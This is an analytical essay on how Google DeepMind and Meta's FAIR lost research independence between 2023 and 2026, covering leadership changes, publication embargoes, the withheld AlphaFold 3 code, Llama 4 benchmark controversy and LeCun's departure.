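By the summer of 2026, Google was behind again. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, had briefly put the company level with or ahead of its competitors, but new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had overtaken it. According to the Reuters investigation, Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting in April that the lab had to move faster. Google had planned to release its next flagship model in June but delayed it after internal tests showed the model still trailed competitors in areas such as coding.

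Four of the people who spoke to Reuters blamed the delay on how Google organised the work. Digi24's *Culisele deciziilor de la vârful Google*, a Romanian account of the same investigation, says they described a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many leaders, which had left too few resources for areas that later became essential. They also complained of bureaucracy. If they were right, merging the labs was not enough to give Google the quick decisions Hassabis promised in 2023.

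In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's three technical leaders, left Google for OpenAI. He had also left in 2021, after Google refused to release his chatbot, and the company had paid billions to bring him and his team back. Google was releasing chatbots by then, so his old complaint cannot explain why he left again.

On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis would give up daily management of Google DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that Hassabis would become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and would continue to run Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu would lead Google DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and would remain chief AI architect. He would oversee Gemini, the lab's research on advanced AI, the Gemini app and the developer teams.

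Google did not appoint another chief executive for the lab. It abolished the separate title, as Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) notes. Of the other two founders, Suleyman is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, and Legg is still at Google DeepMind as its chief AGI scientist. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the general AI that the founders set out to build.)

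Hassabis wrote that AGI was close and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Other accounts emphasise a struggle for control. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* summarises the Financial Times, whose dozen sources described a transfer of power to California, where Google wanted to turn Gemini into a bigger business. The Week's *Google* (2026) quotes Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote that people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out among senior executives. Both explanations could be partly true, because someone can tire of managing a product business while losing an argument about how to run it.

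On the same day, Google confirmed that Dean was leaving after 27 years. He founded a company called Discovery Loop with Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, who had built much of Google's computing infrastructure with Dean. Gemini's three technical leaders, Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer, had now all left.

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. It aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean told the New York Times that being outside a public company would let the team make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). This is a mild criticism of Google as a place to do research. Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, pointed to two other reasons for Dean to leave, the large amount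 of venture funding available and the chance to run his own company. The parting was evidently friendly, as Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop and agreed to supply it with computing.

The next day the lab held an all-staff meeting. Most employees had learned of the change only when it became public. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that daily work would stay the same. Staff also heard that some teams would move from Google DeepMind to the main company. Asianet Newsable's *Google's Sergey Brin Has Reportedly Urged AI Talent To Go All In* describes these as non-technical support groups, so the transfer did not directly reduce the number of researchers, but it made the lab more dependent on Google for routine operations.

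### Gemini 4 and the months since

Google announced Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, on 30 September 2026 and made it generally available on 13 October. Carbon, for the most difficult work, followed on 10 November; Hydrogen, for quick and cheap tasks, on 12 November; and Neon, for tasks in between, on 18 November. Google removed Argon from the Gemini app when it released Neon, about seven weeks after announcing Argon, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026).

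The new models brought Google back to around the level of its main rivals. Neon scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, compared with 65 for Anthropic's best model and 62 for OpenAI's. At launch, it ranked first on a separate index of coding ability, the area where Google had been weakest.

Kavukcuoglu told Stephen Morris of the Financial Times in late November that the lab had chosen the investments needed for this recovery six or seven months earlier, according to the Arabic translation published by the newspaper Al Bayan. That would be in April or May, when Hassabis was still chief executive, though Kavukcuoglu was already supervising Gemini. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about whether Google needed to change the lab's leadership in August.

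Kavukcuoglu also said in the interview that the lab's strategy and focus had not changed, and he still described AGI as its guiding aim. He said he still worked closely with Hassabis, but that Hassabis's priorities had moved away from research on the most advanced language models. DeepMind had the same aim of AGI in 2010, but its founders pursued it with Atari games and Go, while Google now pursues it through a family of models that it also sells.

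### A lost laboratory, or science by other means?

One view is that Google has lost a research lab and kept a large product team with the same name. Another is that the lab still does science, but now does more of it through Gemini and through companies outside Google DeepMind. There is strong evidence that Google has ended most of the lab's independence, but much weaker evidence that it has ended the research.

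DeepMind's founders tried for years to get legal protection from their owner but had failed by 2021. After that, its independence depended largely on Hassabis. Three people said he had made winning a Nobel Prize a DeepMind business objective, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Insiders also said he had resisted some efforts that could have earned Alphabet money or improved its position in AI. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. Even by their account, though, he was a powerful executive who cared a great deal about science. He gave up the authority to decide what the lab worked on. Cai's *Les coulisses des changements au sein de la direction de Google* reports that he has few direct reports as chair and that, according to a Google spokesperson, Kavukcuoglu has the final say on major decisions.

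A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that senior leaders at Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI models to other companies, cheered Kavukcuoglu's appointment. According to the source, they thought it would be good for sales and expected him to make Gemini more product-oriented. This is one anonymous person's account, and Google Cloud's managers would naturally hope for a lab that gave them more to sell. But they had some basis for comparing the two men, because Kavukcuoglu had worked with them more directly than Hassabis had.

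Hassabis presented the lab as successful at both jobs, calling it "the AI engine room of Google" and saying its fundamental and scientific research still led the world. But his memo was meant to reassure several thousand anxious employees, so the lab's actual projects are better evidence.

Former AlphaFold researchers had joined the projects in enzyme design, fusion and genomics, and Pichai singled out new robotics results in the week before the leadership change. In October Google announced Genie 4, a world model, which simulates an environment and how it responds to actions. In a post quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, had used world models as his example of research that Hassabis valued although it mattered less to Google's current competition. So it is a good sign for the lab's research that work on Genie continued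 after the change.

It is not a very strong sign, because the lab had almost certainly started work on Genie 4 before August. Research often takes years, so projects that appear in late 2026 mostly reflect decisions made under Hassabis. Newsroom America also lists a quantum-computing breakthrough among Google's October announcements, but quantum computing stayed in Google Research in both 2023 and 2024, so the breakthrough is not evidence about the former DeepMind.

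Kohli's plan to build scientific assistants on Gemini is the best argument that the lab has changed its methods and kept its purpose. If it works, researchers in many fields could benefit, including those whose problems would never have become one of DeepMind's grand challenges. It also makes science and product development hard to tell apart. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, which announced the model's general release, Kavukcuoglu (2026) listed scientists among its users, along with developers, businesses and consumers. Biologists who look up a protein in the AlphaFold database get a finished scientific result, but when they use Gemini they are Google's customers and still have to make the discovery themselves.

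Discovery Loop does not fit this argument well. Its founders want to automate scientific research, which is close to what Kohli says Google DeepMind is trying to do, and they left despite having access to Google's models and computing. But Alphabet has a stake in their company, as it does in Isomorphic Labs. Alphabet may have decided that some long-term science does better outside a unit that has to release a new model every few weeks.

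The lab's own science will depend heavily on how Google divides its computing power. Part of Kavukcuoglu's job as chief AI architect is to help settle disputes over the company's AI chips, which are in short supply. He told the Financial Times that dividing them was not a zero-sum game, because research, products and infrastructure strengthen one another. That is plausible for research that improves Gemini, but a fusion project may do nothing for Gemini while using chips that the model-builders need. Kavukcuoglu also said in the interview that "being at the frontier is priority zero", according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

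## How did Google tighten control over publication?

Google's researchers still publish a great deal, but since early 2023 the company has delayed some papers and refused to release others. Google has not made its publication policy public, so the evidence comes from a few remarks by senior people and from press reports that rely mostly on unnamed staff. This evidence is stronger for the overall tightening than for the details.

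### The first restrictions

DeepMind had doubts about publishing some of its work even before ChatGPT appeared. In early 2022 it published Chinchilla, a study showing that developers had trained many of the best language models inefficiently and explaining how to get a more capable model from the same computing power. This information would be very useful to a competitor. In an interview published in January 2023, Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether releasing the study would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies could use it to build stronger models without proper safeguards. DeepMind went ahead partly because other people already knew about the problem.

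That reasoning applies to trade secrets as well as to dangerous knowledge. In the inequality R + A + T > p × L, the right-hand side should include only the business a company loses because it published. If rivals already know a result, keeping it secret protects very little.

Hassabis also complained in the interview about "freeloaders", including some nation states, who read the field's papers but contribute none of their own. He suggested that the industry might soon have to stop publishing so openly. He cited both safety and competition, and since both were reasons to publish less, it is difficult to tell how much each mattered to him.

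A month later, in February 2023, Dean told his research staff at Google's other lab to hold back papers until the work had become a product, the Washington Post reported that May. The instruction came two months before Google merged the labs, so the merger can't have started the tightening, although it may have spread it.

Dean later described a looser policy. In an interview released in February 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him and Shazeer whether they regretted publishing the transformer paper. Shazeer said he was glad the idea had spread, but that Google now published "a little less" of what it was doing. Dean said Google might never publish its most critical results. He said it put others into products first and then decided whether to publish them, perhaps in a short account that left out some of the details, and that it still published other work openly.

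Dean's example of publishing after a launch was the camera in Google's Pixel phones. The team developed a way to take good photographs in very low light, put it into the phone, and then published a research paper about it. A delay like this makes other researchers wait, but they eventually get the method.

If Google had applied the February 2023 instruction literally, no paper could have come out before a product based on it, and the large share of research that never becomes a product would have stayed secret forever. Dean's later account suggests that Google either never enforced the rule so strictly or had relaxed it by the time he spoke.

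### The embargo and approvals reported in 2025

The most detailed account of the rules is a Financial Times report of 1 April 2025. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's lead in AI.

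*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the report, describes two changes. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other material), and researchers now needed several approvals before they could publish. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the lab blocked some papers entirely.

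Seven people are a small part of a lab with several thousand employees, and scientists who are angry about a rejected paper are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But DeepMind did not deny that it had changed its rules. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the lab said it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. The lab also argued that the new process prevented wasted effort by telling researchers early which work they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. The blogger Joshua Berkowitz includes both replies in his summary of the report.

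The claim about wasted effort is reasonable, since a team that learns in its first week that it won't be able to publish can choose another project, rather than finding out after a year of work. But early decisions could also steer researchers away from a subject before anyone has written a paper on it, and the lab would then have no rejected paper to count.

### What would happen to a new paper?

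Suppose a team at Google DeepMind finishes a paper on a way to train language models with 20% less computing power. Before 2023, the team might have posted a preprint within days, and rivals could have been testing the method within about two weeks.

Under the reported rules, the team must first find out if the paper counts as strategic. This one almost certainly would, since it concerns generative AI and would save a competitor a lot of money. The team must then persuade several people that it is worth publishing. The published accounts don't say who these people are, what standard they use, or whether any one of them can stop a paper alone.

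If everyone agrees, the six-month embargo might run until 1 September. The delay could be longer, because each big conference is held once a year, and a paper that misses the deadline for one may have to wait for another. If a rival discovered the same method in June and published first, the Google team would lose most of the credit, even though it had finished three months earlier.

The reviewers might instead ask for a shorter paper that reports the 20% saving but leaves out the settings needed to reproduce it. Or they might refuse permission to publish, and Google would use the method in Gemini without telling anyone. Even if the full paper comes out, the lab can still keep the code private.

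A paper on controlling a nuclear fusion reactor would probably be much easier to publish, because it has little to do with generative AI and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could use it to improve a chatbot. The rules could therefore seem severe to one group of researchers and barely noticeable to another in the same building.

These restrictions affect outsiders in different ways, and some are much easier to detect than others.

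| Restriction | What outsiders lose | Can they tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time, though they get the result eventually | Rarely, unless the paper says when the work was done |
| Refusal | The whole result | No, unless someone at the lab talks |
| Removal of detail | The ability to rebuild the method from the paper | Usually, if they try to rebuild it |
| Withholding code or weights | The ability to run, check or modify the system easily | Yes, on the day the paper appears |

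Anyone can check whether a paper came with code, but outsiders know about refused papers almost entirely from people who spoke anonymously. The better examples of withheld code therefore don't show that Google withholds code more often than it refuses papers.

Removing detail matters most for work on Gemini. The 2017 transformer paper gave competitors enough detail to build the system themselves. Dean has said that a comparable idea today might go straight into Gemini, with only a brief description or none. According to Berkowitz's summary, a current researcher told the Financial Times that the lab would be unlikely to release something like the transformer paper now. This is one person's prediction, but it agrees with what Dean said publicly two months earlier.

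### Papers that might embarrass Google or a rival

Some of the scientists also accused the lab of holding back research because of how it would look. That was a more serious accusation than keeping a valuable technique secret, which a company has fairly obvious reasons to do.

Three former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or show that Gemini was weaker than rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Investing.com's summary. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says researchers reported that the lab had held back such studies, along with others showing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily says the lab blocked some papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid appearing "hostile".

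Withholding an unflattering comparison can mislead readers about how good a model is, which is a different harm from keeping a method secret. Suppose Google's researchers compare Gemini with a competitor on ten tasks, and each model wins five. If Google publishes all ten results, readers see that the models are about equal. If it withholds three of Gemini's defeats, readers see five wins and two defeats, a 71% win rate. Every published result is correct, but anyone who relies on them will overestimate Gemini.

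A company could have good reason to delay a paper about a rival's vulnerabilities. Security researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public, because criminals could use the description to exploit it. That would justify a delay of weeks or months, whether the flaw was in a rival's software or Google's own, but not blocking a paper permanently to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI.

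There is less evidence for these accusations than for the embargo. Dean and Hassabis have both said publicly that competition affects what the lab shares, but neither has said that the lab suppresses unflattering results. DeepMind replied that it publishes hundreds of papers a year, but that doesn't rule the accusations out, because a lab could publish that many and still block a few that its product managers disliked. As with Gebru's paper in 2020, outsiders can't check for bias without seeing what else Google rejected.

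The restrictions also affect researchers personally, because they use papers to show other employers what they can do. One person told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", in ITdaily's wording, and some scientists cited the restrictions as their direct reason for leaving.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is the clearest example of Google publishing a paper while withholding the software. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind built with Isomorphic Labs, could also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and many drugs. This made it much more useful for designing medicines, which is Isomorphic's business.

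On 8 May 2024, Nature published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), which describes the main parts of the network and how they had changed since AlphaFold 2. It explains, for example, that the system starts with randomly placed atoms and repeatedly adjusts them until they form a structure. This method can invent neat shapes for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape, and the paper explains how the team reduced the problem by training the network on predictions from an older version of AlphaFold. It also lists the public databases that supplied the training data.

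But they released no code or weights. The paper came with pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the program that a computer can't run, and scientists could request predictions for non-commercial work on a free website. The site initially allowed ten predictions a day. That was enough for a biologist interested in one pair of proteins, but testing 10,000 pairs would have taken almost three years. Google later raised the limit to 20, which would still have meant well over a year.

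The site also accepted only small molecules from a fixed list, so scientists couldn't enter a new drug candidate, even though predicting how drugs bind to proteins was one of the paper's main claims. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues argued in an open letter to Nature, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that this made the claim impossible to test. They estimated that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that even then, people might not be able to confirm that it matched the original.

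One of the letter's ten authors, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code, but did not get it. He told the journal's editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, and they did not give him the revised paper to review, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. By the end of May, more than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter.

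Nature's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision. She told Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code after considering several factors, including biosecurity, the risk that someone could use the work to make a biological weapon. In an editorial, Nature also argued that journals should work with private companies so that more of their research is peer reviewed. This is a fair point, because a company that can't publish on its own terms may not publish at all. The open letter's signatories accepted that companies are free to profit from their inventions, but argued that the paper contained only enough information for an announcement on a company website, not for a scientific article.

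Google's commercial interest explains the decision to keep AlphaFold 3's code back better than biosecurity does. On the day of publication, Google announced in *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* that Isomorphic was already using the system on its own drug projects and with pharmaceutical companies. The public website excluded commercial work and new drug molecules, which a competing drug company would have wanted most. Biosecurity is not a very convincing reason because, as GEN reports, Jumper said the team had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the system's benefits far outweighed its marginal risks.

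After the protests began, Kohli and Isomorphic's chief AI officer, Max Jaderberg, said they were working on a release for academics within six months. On 11 November 2024, Google published the code and offered the weights to academic researchers. The code was free to download under a Creative Commons licence, but researchers needed Google's permission to get the weights, according to VentureBeat. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told a mailing list for scientists the same day that this meant filling in a form and waiting two or three days. Commercial use was still forbidden.

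The release also left out the code for training the model. A few weeks later, *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), a short note attached to the original paper, specified that Google had released the inference code, which runs a model that has already been trained. With this code and the weights, academics could finally make large numbers of predictions and study where the system failed. Researchers who wanted to train their own version, perhaps on private data about drugs, would still have to write the training code themselves. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University had already begun rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the published description, partly for this purpose.

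The six-month gap resembles the embargo that the Financial Times reported a year later, but an embargo delays the whole paper. Google published AlphaFold 3's method in May and delayed only the software. This gave it the prestige of a Nature paper immediately while making it hard for rival drug companies to use the result. In the inequality, Google kept most of R and reduced p.

The protest probably affected the outcome, but it is hard to say how much. Google kept its promise to academics and may have made that promise because of the outcry, but we don't know whether it had planned a release anyway. Similar protests are less likely over Gemini papers, because scientists can't demand the code for a paper they have never seen.

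### The rules in 2026

Hassabis discussed the issue again before the World Economic Forum in January 2026. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), he said commercial pressure meant companies could no longer share some research so openly, which he called a shame but understandable. He also thought the loss of open research was one of several things slowing AI down, and that slower progress might be good because society had a lot to sort out before AGI.

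This is an unusual defence of secrecy, since companies normally keep research private to get ahead. The two aims can conflict. If Google withholds a discovery, the field as a whole may move more slowly, but Google can still use it to build stronger models, and its competitors may respond by hiding their own discoveries.

There is no sign that Google replaced the 2025 rules in 2026. Nolan's August article still described the six-month embargo and the tougher review, and mentioned no later change. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab that month and could change the rules without announcing it, just as Google never announced the earlier ones.

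The restrictions may be making it harder for Google to hire and keep researchers, as the inequality would predict. In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of hiring for research and advanced engineering across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%, according to figures Nolan reports from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff using public information. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed. But staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned large cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, so the rules may explain only a small part of the fall.

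Departures also make an embargo less effective. Albergotti writes that people at leading AI labs often told him secrecy hardly affects progress, because researchers change employers so quickly that the labs might as well publish. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's study, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Former employees may have to keep certain secrets, but they still know which approaches worked and which didn't. If strict publication rules persuade even a few senior researchers to leave, Google's competitors could learn more from hiring them than from the papers.

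## What happened to FAIR at Meta?

Google merged its two labs and asked the leaders of DeepMind to build its main AI models. Meta instead set up new groups alongside FAIR, made them responsible for its language models, and later put FAIR under an executive from outside the company. FAIR still exists, but it no longer builds Meta's best-known models, and its founder has left to do his long-term research elsewhere.

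### How FAIR lost Llama

FAIR's position began to weaken before ChatGPT appeared. *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by 2022 Meta had moved the lab into Reality Labs, its division for virtual and augmented reality, and that many researchers left as a result. Google, by contrast, merged its labs only after competition from OpenAI gave it a reason to move faster.

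FAIR regained some of its standing in February 2023, when it published a paper on Llama, its large language model. Many people in the industry thought Meta had fallen far behind OpenAI, and Goldman calls Llama the first freely available model that could rival the leading companies' models. Llama 2 followed that July.

In the same year, Meta set up GenAI, a separate product group for generative AI, under vice president Ahmad Al-Dahle. After Llama 2, a GenAI team took over work on Llama, and FAIR had little more to do with it. In January 2024, about a year after the first Llama paper, Meta combined FAIR and GenAI in one larger group, a change that a former FAIR leader described to Goldman as a "blow".

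By then FAIR had already lost most of the team behind the first Llama, with more than half of the paper's 14 authors leaving within about six months. Goldman cites press reports that attribute the departures to a fight over computing power with another Meta research team, which was building a rival model that the company later abandoned. Two of the researchers founded Mistral AI, a French competitor, and another joined Apple. At Google, almost a quarter of the full-time AlphaFold authors left over roughly five years. Fourteen people is a small sample, but FAIR clearly lost researchers behind its most valuable result much faster than Google lost those behind AlphaFold.

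### The dispute over a "slow death"

Joelle Pineau, who had led FAIR for about two years, announced in early April 2025 that she would leave Meta at the end of May. Goldman then interviewed seven former Meta employees, including several from FAIR. One said the lab had been "dying a slow death", and others gave similar accounts. A researcher who left in 2021 recalled that people at FAIR could suggest a project in robotics, vision or speech to their manager and simply start work on it. He thought companies across the industry were now pushing researchers into generative AI.

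LeCun told Goldman that this was "most definitely not the death of FAIR". He called it a new beginning in which GenAI would handle products, leaving FAIR to concentrate on what he called advanced machine intelligence (AMI), meaning systems that understand the world, reason, plan and learn as efficiently as people and animals. Meta wrote that its commitment to the lab remained strong. Pineau said that the company still supported exploratory research and that the time was right for her personally to move on.

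Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. People who have left a lab may judge it harshly, and Meta was looking for Pineau's successor, so it had a reason to deny that the lab was dying. Evidence on computing power and staff should be more reliable, but there isn't much of it.

The former employees said FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams, and Meta would neither confirm nor deny this. The fight over Llama in 2023 makes their claim believable, but nobody has published figures. A smaller share also does not always mean less computing power. For example, if Meta tripled its computing power while FAIR's share fell from 40% to 20%, the lab would have 50% more than before. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, so FAIR's share could have fallen without the lab having to run smaller experiments.

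FAIR had around 1,000 employees in early 2025, according to a Financial Times figure that Goldman cites. She also counted at least eight leading researchers who had left over the past year. Eight people are under 1% of the staff, but losing senior researchers does disproportionate damage because they choose the projects and attract other people.

Some former researchers accepted the change or welcomed it. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, called the old arrangement a "honeymoon period" and thought the return to products was natural. Erik Meijer, whose team Meta laid off in 2022, said it would be great if FAIR disappeared. He thought companies should pay universities to do basic research, without conditions, and keep their own researchers close to the product teams. Another researcher expected companies to return to exploratory research once they had exploited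 the current ideas.

### Llama 4 and the new division

Meijer's plan works only if the product teams leave researchers enough room to develop ideas for later products. According to Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, its teams did not. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, that a company needs some people improving its current model and others looking for entirely new approaches. He said Meta had put everything into Llama 3, including the ideas it would have needed later, and had "unwittingly killed the pipeline". When it began building Llama 4, it was behind on reasoning and on mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of a large network runs for each piece of text.

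Bosworth did not blame the treatment of FAIR for this, but the problem developed after a product group had taken Llama away from the research lab. His account deserves some weight because he is a senior executive admitting a mistake by his own company.

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, and the release went badly. An experimental version briefly ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of unnamed models, but Meta released a different version to the public (Buntz, 2025, *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers*). Critics also suspected that Meta had trained the models on the test questions, which a vice president denied. The Decoder reports that LeCun later told the Financial Times the results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different tests. This is consistent with the denial, since a company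 can pick its best model for each test without training any of them on the questions. LeCun was criticising other people's work, as he had had almost nothing to do with the language models since the first Llama.

According to LeCun, Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and sidelined all of GenAI. FAIR had not built the model, but the reorganisation that followed changed the lab too. In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a data company, and made its co-founder Alexandr Wang Meta's first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2026). Zuckerberg then created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, for Wang, who was 28, to lead. In a memo that Fortune (2025) published, Zuckerberg placed FAIR in the division with the existing model-building and product teams, and added a new lab to develop the next generation of models.

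Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes Wang's appointment as a bet that an outsider's urgency could succeed where Meta's established AI organisation had struggled. Google instead put longtime DeepMind researchers in charge of its models, first Hassabis and then Kavukcuoglu. Meta had also chosen a veteran to lead FAIR. In May it had hired Rob Fergus, who helped found the lab in 2013 and had since spent five years as a research director at DeepMind, to replace Pineau, according to Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab*. But Fergus ran one team in a division that Wang controlled.

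In July Meta named Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, as chief scientist of the superintelligence group. LeCun would continue as chief scientist of FAIR and report to Wang, according to Wagner (2025).

### Wang's plan for FAIR

In August 2025 Wang split the new division into four teams: TBD Lab, a small group that would train the large models; a product team; an infrastructure team; and FAIR. In a memo that The Verge saw and techyes quoted, Wang called FAIR "an innovation engine for MSL" and said Meta would try to use many of FAIR's ideas in TBD Lab's larger training runs.

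FAIR would still be Meta's main research hub, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*. But The American Bazaar considered the role more active than before, because the lab and the company's AI division had previously exchanged relatively little. FAIR had supplied tools for Facebook's products for years, and now it also had to serve another team of researchers.

This could have been good for FAIR. Researchers with a promising idea often don't have the resources to test it on a very large model, and TBD Lab could do that for them. It might also have repaired the pipeline that Bosworth said Meta had destroyed. But the arrangement also gave researchers a reason to choose ideas that TBD Lab could use soon, and a robotics project might be of no use to a team that trains language models. If TBD Lab took every good idea for its next model, Meta could also repeat the mistake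 it had made with Llama 3.

The reorganisations changed FAIR's place in the company several times in three years.

| Date | FAIR's place in Meta | Team responsible for the main language models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Part of Reality Labs | None yet comparable to Llama |
| February to July 2023 | A research lab, with GenAI as a separate product group | FAIR, for Llama and Llama 2 |
| January 2024 | In one larger group with GenAI | GenAI |
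| Summer 2025 | One team in Meta Superintelligence Labs | TBD Lab |

Wang did not cut any jobs in August, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to "Accelerate" Push Toward Superintelligence*. But analysts told Fortune (2025) that shareholders mostly wanted better products that would hold people's attention and sell more advertising, rather than basic research.

### A new review of FAIR's papers

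Meta then required FAIR's researchers to submit their work for an additional review before publishing it. The Information reported in autumn 2025 that Meta had made this change in "recent weeks". It also reported that the changes led LeCun to tell colleagues in September that perhaps he should resign as FAIR's chief scientist, so Meta had probably introduced the rule, or at least told staff about it, by the end of that month. This was more than two years after Dean's reported instruction to Google's researchers.

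Two people described the rule to The Information, and six said some members of FAIR saw it as a new restriction on their freedom. Meta had also been pushing the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. In terms of the earlier inequality, Meta had started to give more weight to p × L.

Much less is known about this review than about Google's. Published accounts do not cover who carried it out, what would make a paper fail, or whether Meta, like Google, delayed papers by a fixed period. The extra review could have meant a few days of paperwork or an effective ban on some subjects. LeCun's reaction suggests he expected more than paperwork, but he also had other reasons to be unhappy at Meta by then.

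### The job cuts of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 Wang told employees that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs in its superintelligence division. He wrote that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams. Meta spared TBD Lab, which RTÉ reported had only "a few dozen" researchers and engineers, and kept hiring for it.

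Just under 3,000 people remained in the division, according to Buntz, so Meta had cut roughly one job in six. Meta has not said how many of the jobs were in FAIR. A legal notice in California lists at least 318 at Meta's Menlo Park headquarters, but many teams work there. If FAIR still had about 1,000 people and the cuts fell evenly across the division, the lab would have lost around 170, though the true number could be much higher or lower.

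Some of those who lost their jobs may have stayed at Meta. Axios reported that the company encouraged them to apply for other positions there and expected most to find one. But FAIR would still lose any researcher who moved to a product team.

Meta had enough money for research staff. Wired reported that Zuckerberg had offered some recruits as much as $100 million for one year, or $300 million over four, according to Buntz. Meta wanted to spend more on a few people who could train large models and less on its older teams. People who knew the division told CNBC that it had become bloated, and that FAIR and the product teams competed for computing power. If so, Meta had a reasonable case for shrinking it. Meta also cut teams other than FAIR. But it protected the team that built models and cut the one that did long-term research, which fits the former employees' account better than it fits Meta's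 assurance that its plans for FAIR would not change.

### LeCun leaves

On 11 November 2025, less than three weeks after the cuts, Fortune (2025) repeated a Financial Times report that LeCun planned to leave and was in early talks to raise money for a start-up. He left before the end of the year.

His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), has the same name as the research programme he had called FAIR's new beginning in April. LeCun said at a conference in June 2026 that it started as a project inside FAIR, with support from Zuckerberg and Bosworth, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). But as Meta concentrated on catching up with its competitors, it became a less favourable place for the project, and he realised he could raise enough money to continue outside. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief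 executive, Alex LeBrun, is a former head of engineering at FAIR.

AMI Labs works on world models, which simulate an environment. LeCun believes that language models are a slow route to human-level intelligence and that most of Silicon Valley puts too much faith in them, so his disagreement with Meta was partly scientific. Even without the layoffs, a lab whose main job was to improve TBD Lab's language models would have been a poor fit for him. He also disliked the management, and told the Financial Times, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do."

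Events soon undermined LeCun's argument in April 2025 that FAIR would have more freedom for long-term research because GenAI handled the products. Within seven months, Meta had sidelined GenAI, cut FAIR's staff and given the lab a supporting role in building models, and LeCun was preparing to take his research programme elsewhere. Former employees had been right that FAIR was in decline, but the lab is still operating more than a year later.

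Google also lost senior researchers, including Dean, who wanted to do science in their own companies. But Google DeepMind kept working on world models and announced Genie 4 after its change of leadership. At Meta, Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of world models, concluded that he could develop them faster elsewhere.

### Why open weights are not the same as open research

Meta kept releasing Llama's weights throughout FAIR's decline, so anyone who judged the company's openness by its models could easily have missed what was happening to the lab.

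Suppose a university group wants to know why a model gives bad medical advice. With the weights, it can run the model thousands of times, examine its internal calculations, and train it further to see if the fault goes away. The weights are much less useful for finding out whether the model saw the test questions during training, because they contain no list of its training texts. To build a better model, the group needs to know the methods, which a company usually explains in a paper.

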